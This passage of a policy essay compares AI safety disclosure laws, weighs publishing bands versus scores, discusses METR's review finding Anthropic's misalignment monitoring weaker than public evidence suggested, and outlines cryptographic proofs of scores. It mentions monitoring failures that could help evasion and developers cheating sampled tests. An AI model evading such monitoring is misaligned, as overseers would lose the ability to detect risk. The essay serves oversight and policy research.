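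| Law | In effect | What the public receives | What the government receives | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus anything the office requires by regulation | As in California |
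| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, but not from the auditor |
| EU, AI Act and code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, only under narrow conditions | Full framework and a Model Report for each model | Nothing in the framework sent to the AI Office |

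All these governments also receive reports of serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most of them, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

Enforcement had barely begun by late 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats California as still beginning implementation and yet to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. In the EU, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

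Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the strictest European duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the only thing deterring a company from submitting a detailed but false Model Report could be the risk of a fine if someone later shows it to be false.

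### Deciding who sees what

The Frontier Model Forum's three disclosure tiers for biology are meant to match the level of detail to the reader. The Forum recommends that public reports normally give a model's accuracy on benchmarks, and full results when the benchmark itself is public. Companies would find it hard to justify withholding scores from a regulator when their own industry body recommends publishing them.

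Whether to publish elicitation methods is more contentious. The Forum would share them only among trusted networks, because they could help someone misuse the model, but many of the experts it consulted wanted them published. One compromise is to publish how many hours testers spent and the general kinds of tools they used, and share the exact methods only with specialists. For weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, the Forum suggests keeping the details secret for a fixed period, such as 12 months, as an alternative to waiting for a fix.

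STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, covers much of what a regulator would need to judge a chemical or biological test. Reed and colleagues found that companies' reports left out elicitation methods, and there may be good reasons to keep those out of a public report. But the reports also left out what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Including that would reveal little to an attacker, so a regulator could reasonably require it at every level of disclosure.

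A report should also give results with and without safeguards. Suppose Heron solves 62% of the hacking exercises without safeguards and 4% with them, while a weaker model solves 6% without and 4% with. A label based only on the results with safeguards would be the same for both models. But if an attacker found a way around the safeguards, Heron could solve about ten times as many exercises as the weaker model. The Forum recommends publishing a general level of risk before and after safeguards, which would reveal this difference even in broad bands. The regulator would still need both scores to see how much safety depended on the safeguards working.

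Developers' use of their own models needs separate reports, because employees may work with a model for months before its release. The three states require a summary of "any" assessment of this risk, so what officials learn depends on how often the company chooses to assess it. Even a summary every three months could miss a lot, since hazard scores that double every four months would rise by 68% between summaries. A short list of the models in internal use, with the date and type of each test, would at least show officials when a company had no recent results for its strongest model.

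### What METR found in the unpublished version

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report provides an unusually direct test of what a reader gains from a fuller version, because Anthropic published a redacted report and let METR read the internal one. The public *Risk Report* (2026) is long, but it relies on verbal bands for much of its argument. For example, it describes strong hidden abilities as "unlikely" and one kind of severe misalignment as "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

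In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

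METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the label "low" but not on how well it was supported. The reason the risk is low matters for the next model. If monitoring works well, the risk may stay low as models improve, but if the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will probably rise with their abilities. An official who saw only the word "low" could not tell which explanation was true, and the public version would have made good monitoring seem a more likely explanation than METR thought it was.

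The comparison does not show that Anthropic chose its redactions to look better. Examples of monitoring failures are unflattering, but they could also help someone evade the monitoring, so a company that cared only about security might withhold the same ones. An outsider cannot tell which motive was behind the redactions, but someone with both the redacted and full versions can report whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

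METR has made a practice of saying whether redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its joint report on four companies, it stated that none was, except where noted. A regulator could attach a similar statement to every public label. The public would then know when a band depended on evidence it could not see, and when that evidence conflicted with the public evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's internal report and lacked the access that the company has since promised evaluators. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording, clarification and methodology. Anthropic allowed a very critical review to appear, which is some evidence that it did not abuse its veto, but readers would not normally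 learn about a review that a company had blocked.

METR drew on much more unpublished data for its November review of the risks from automated AI research, and its terms have also improved. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. Embedded evaluators could therefore give the public more information than a band without releasing the underlying records.

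### Proving a band without revealing the score

A developer can also use cryptography to make a coarse label believable, by proving that a score lies within a band without showing the score to anyone, including the regulator.

The developer first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gˢhʳ,

where s is the score and g and h are public numbers in a special kind of arithmetic. Nobody can work out s from C, because r disguises it. Nor can the developer later pretend that C contained a different score, as long as it does not know how g and h are related.

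Suppose the band runs from 60 to 79 and Heron's score, s, is 62. The developer has to show that s − 60 and 79 − s are both at least zero. Here they are 2 and 17, or 00010 and 10001 in binary. The developer commits to each of the ten digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Anyone can then combine the digit commitments and check that they match C. A developer with a score of 82 could not produce this proof, because 79 − 82 is negative and cannot be written with five binary digits.

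An ordinary computer can produce and check such a proof in a fraction of a second. But the proof shows only that the committed number lies between 60 and 79, and the developer could have made that number up. To connect the proof to a real test, an independent tester could run the test and sign the commitment, or the developer could prove that a particular model produced the answers.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for the second approach. The company commits to a model and can then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If the price of GPT-6 Astra's typical success on Zero Energy rose in proportion, it would go from $429 to between $30,000 and $41,000.

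A regulator could save money by demanding proofs for only a random sample of attempts after the test. In a test of 400 attempts, proving 20 would add about four times the original cost. If the developer had secretly used a weaker model for 80 attempts, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But a developer whose model scored near a cutoff could change the result by cheating on fewer attempts. A model that succeeds 82% of the time would drop below 80% if the developer spoiled nine attempts, and a sample of 20 would include any of those nine only 37% of the time.

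Proofs of this kind would also leave most of the earlier problems unsolved. They could not show that the test was sound, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, or that the developer had reported its first run rather than its best. The developer could also commit to a weak model for the test and release a stronger one. To rule that out, the regulator would have to check that the released product's responses came from the committed model.

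If a trusted regulator can see the score, it can sign the label itself, which is much less work. The proofs are more useful when the parties have no inspector they all trust, as when rival companies or governments agree to stop at a certain level of ability. Anthropic suggests that its system could help to verify agreements to slow AI development. The same mathematics could let a developer combine the commitments for two successive models to prove that its score had risen by less than 10 points, without revealing either score.

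### Objections to full access for regulators

If an agency holds detailed results from every developer, one leak or break-in could expose all of them. The risk is serious for information such as unpatched weaknesses and instructions for dangerous biological work, but much smaller for scores. Officials could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to, and keep only the scores and their own conclusions. California already restricts reports on internal use to staff who need them.

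California exempts internal-use reports and incident reports from public-records requests, but SB 53 does not mention detailed test results for released models. A company that volunteered those results would have to rely on more general legal protection for its trade secrets. Lawmakers could extend the exemption to cover them, which would remove one of the better reasons for companies to send only bands.

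Agencies may also lack the staff to use what they receive. Reading the reports is probably less of a difficulty than repeating doubtful tests, which takes far more time and rarer skills. If developers sent 30 reports a year, each as long as Anthropic's 186-page report, one person reading 20 pages an hour would need about seven working weeks. An agency with few experts could use the labels to decide which models to examine first and then turn to the scores. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so they can pay for staff without relying on money that a company may choose to withdraw.

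Officials may become too close to the companies they supervise. The few people who understand frontier AI models well move between governments, research groups and developers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but if only officials can see the scores, the public cannot check whether the officials were too lenient.

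*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar objection to embedded evaluators. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that it also has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's critical reviews show that it can be useful without such authority, but not that it could make Anthropic act on a bad result. That is a good reason to give the same detail to an agency that can.

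Secrecy also slows the development of better tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an official with all the records may still not know how to interpret them. Outside researchers could help find mistakes in the methods, but only if they can see the evidence.

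This is a strong argument against publishing only bands when the science is so unsettled, but it does not mean developers must publish everything. They could release scores, error estimates and general methods immediately, and withhold exploitable details until they had fixed the weaknesses.
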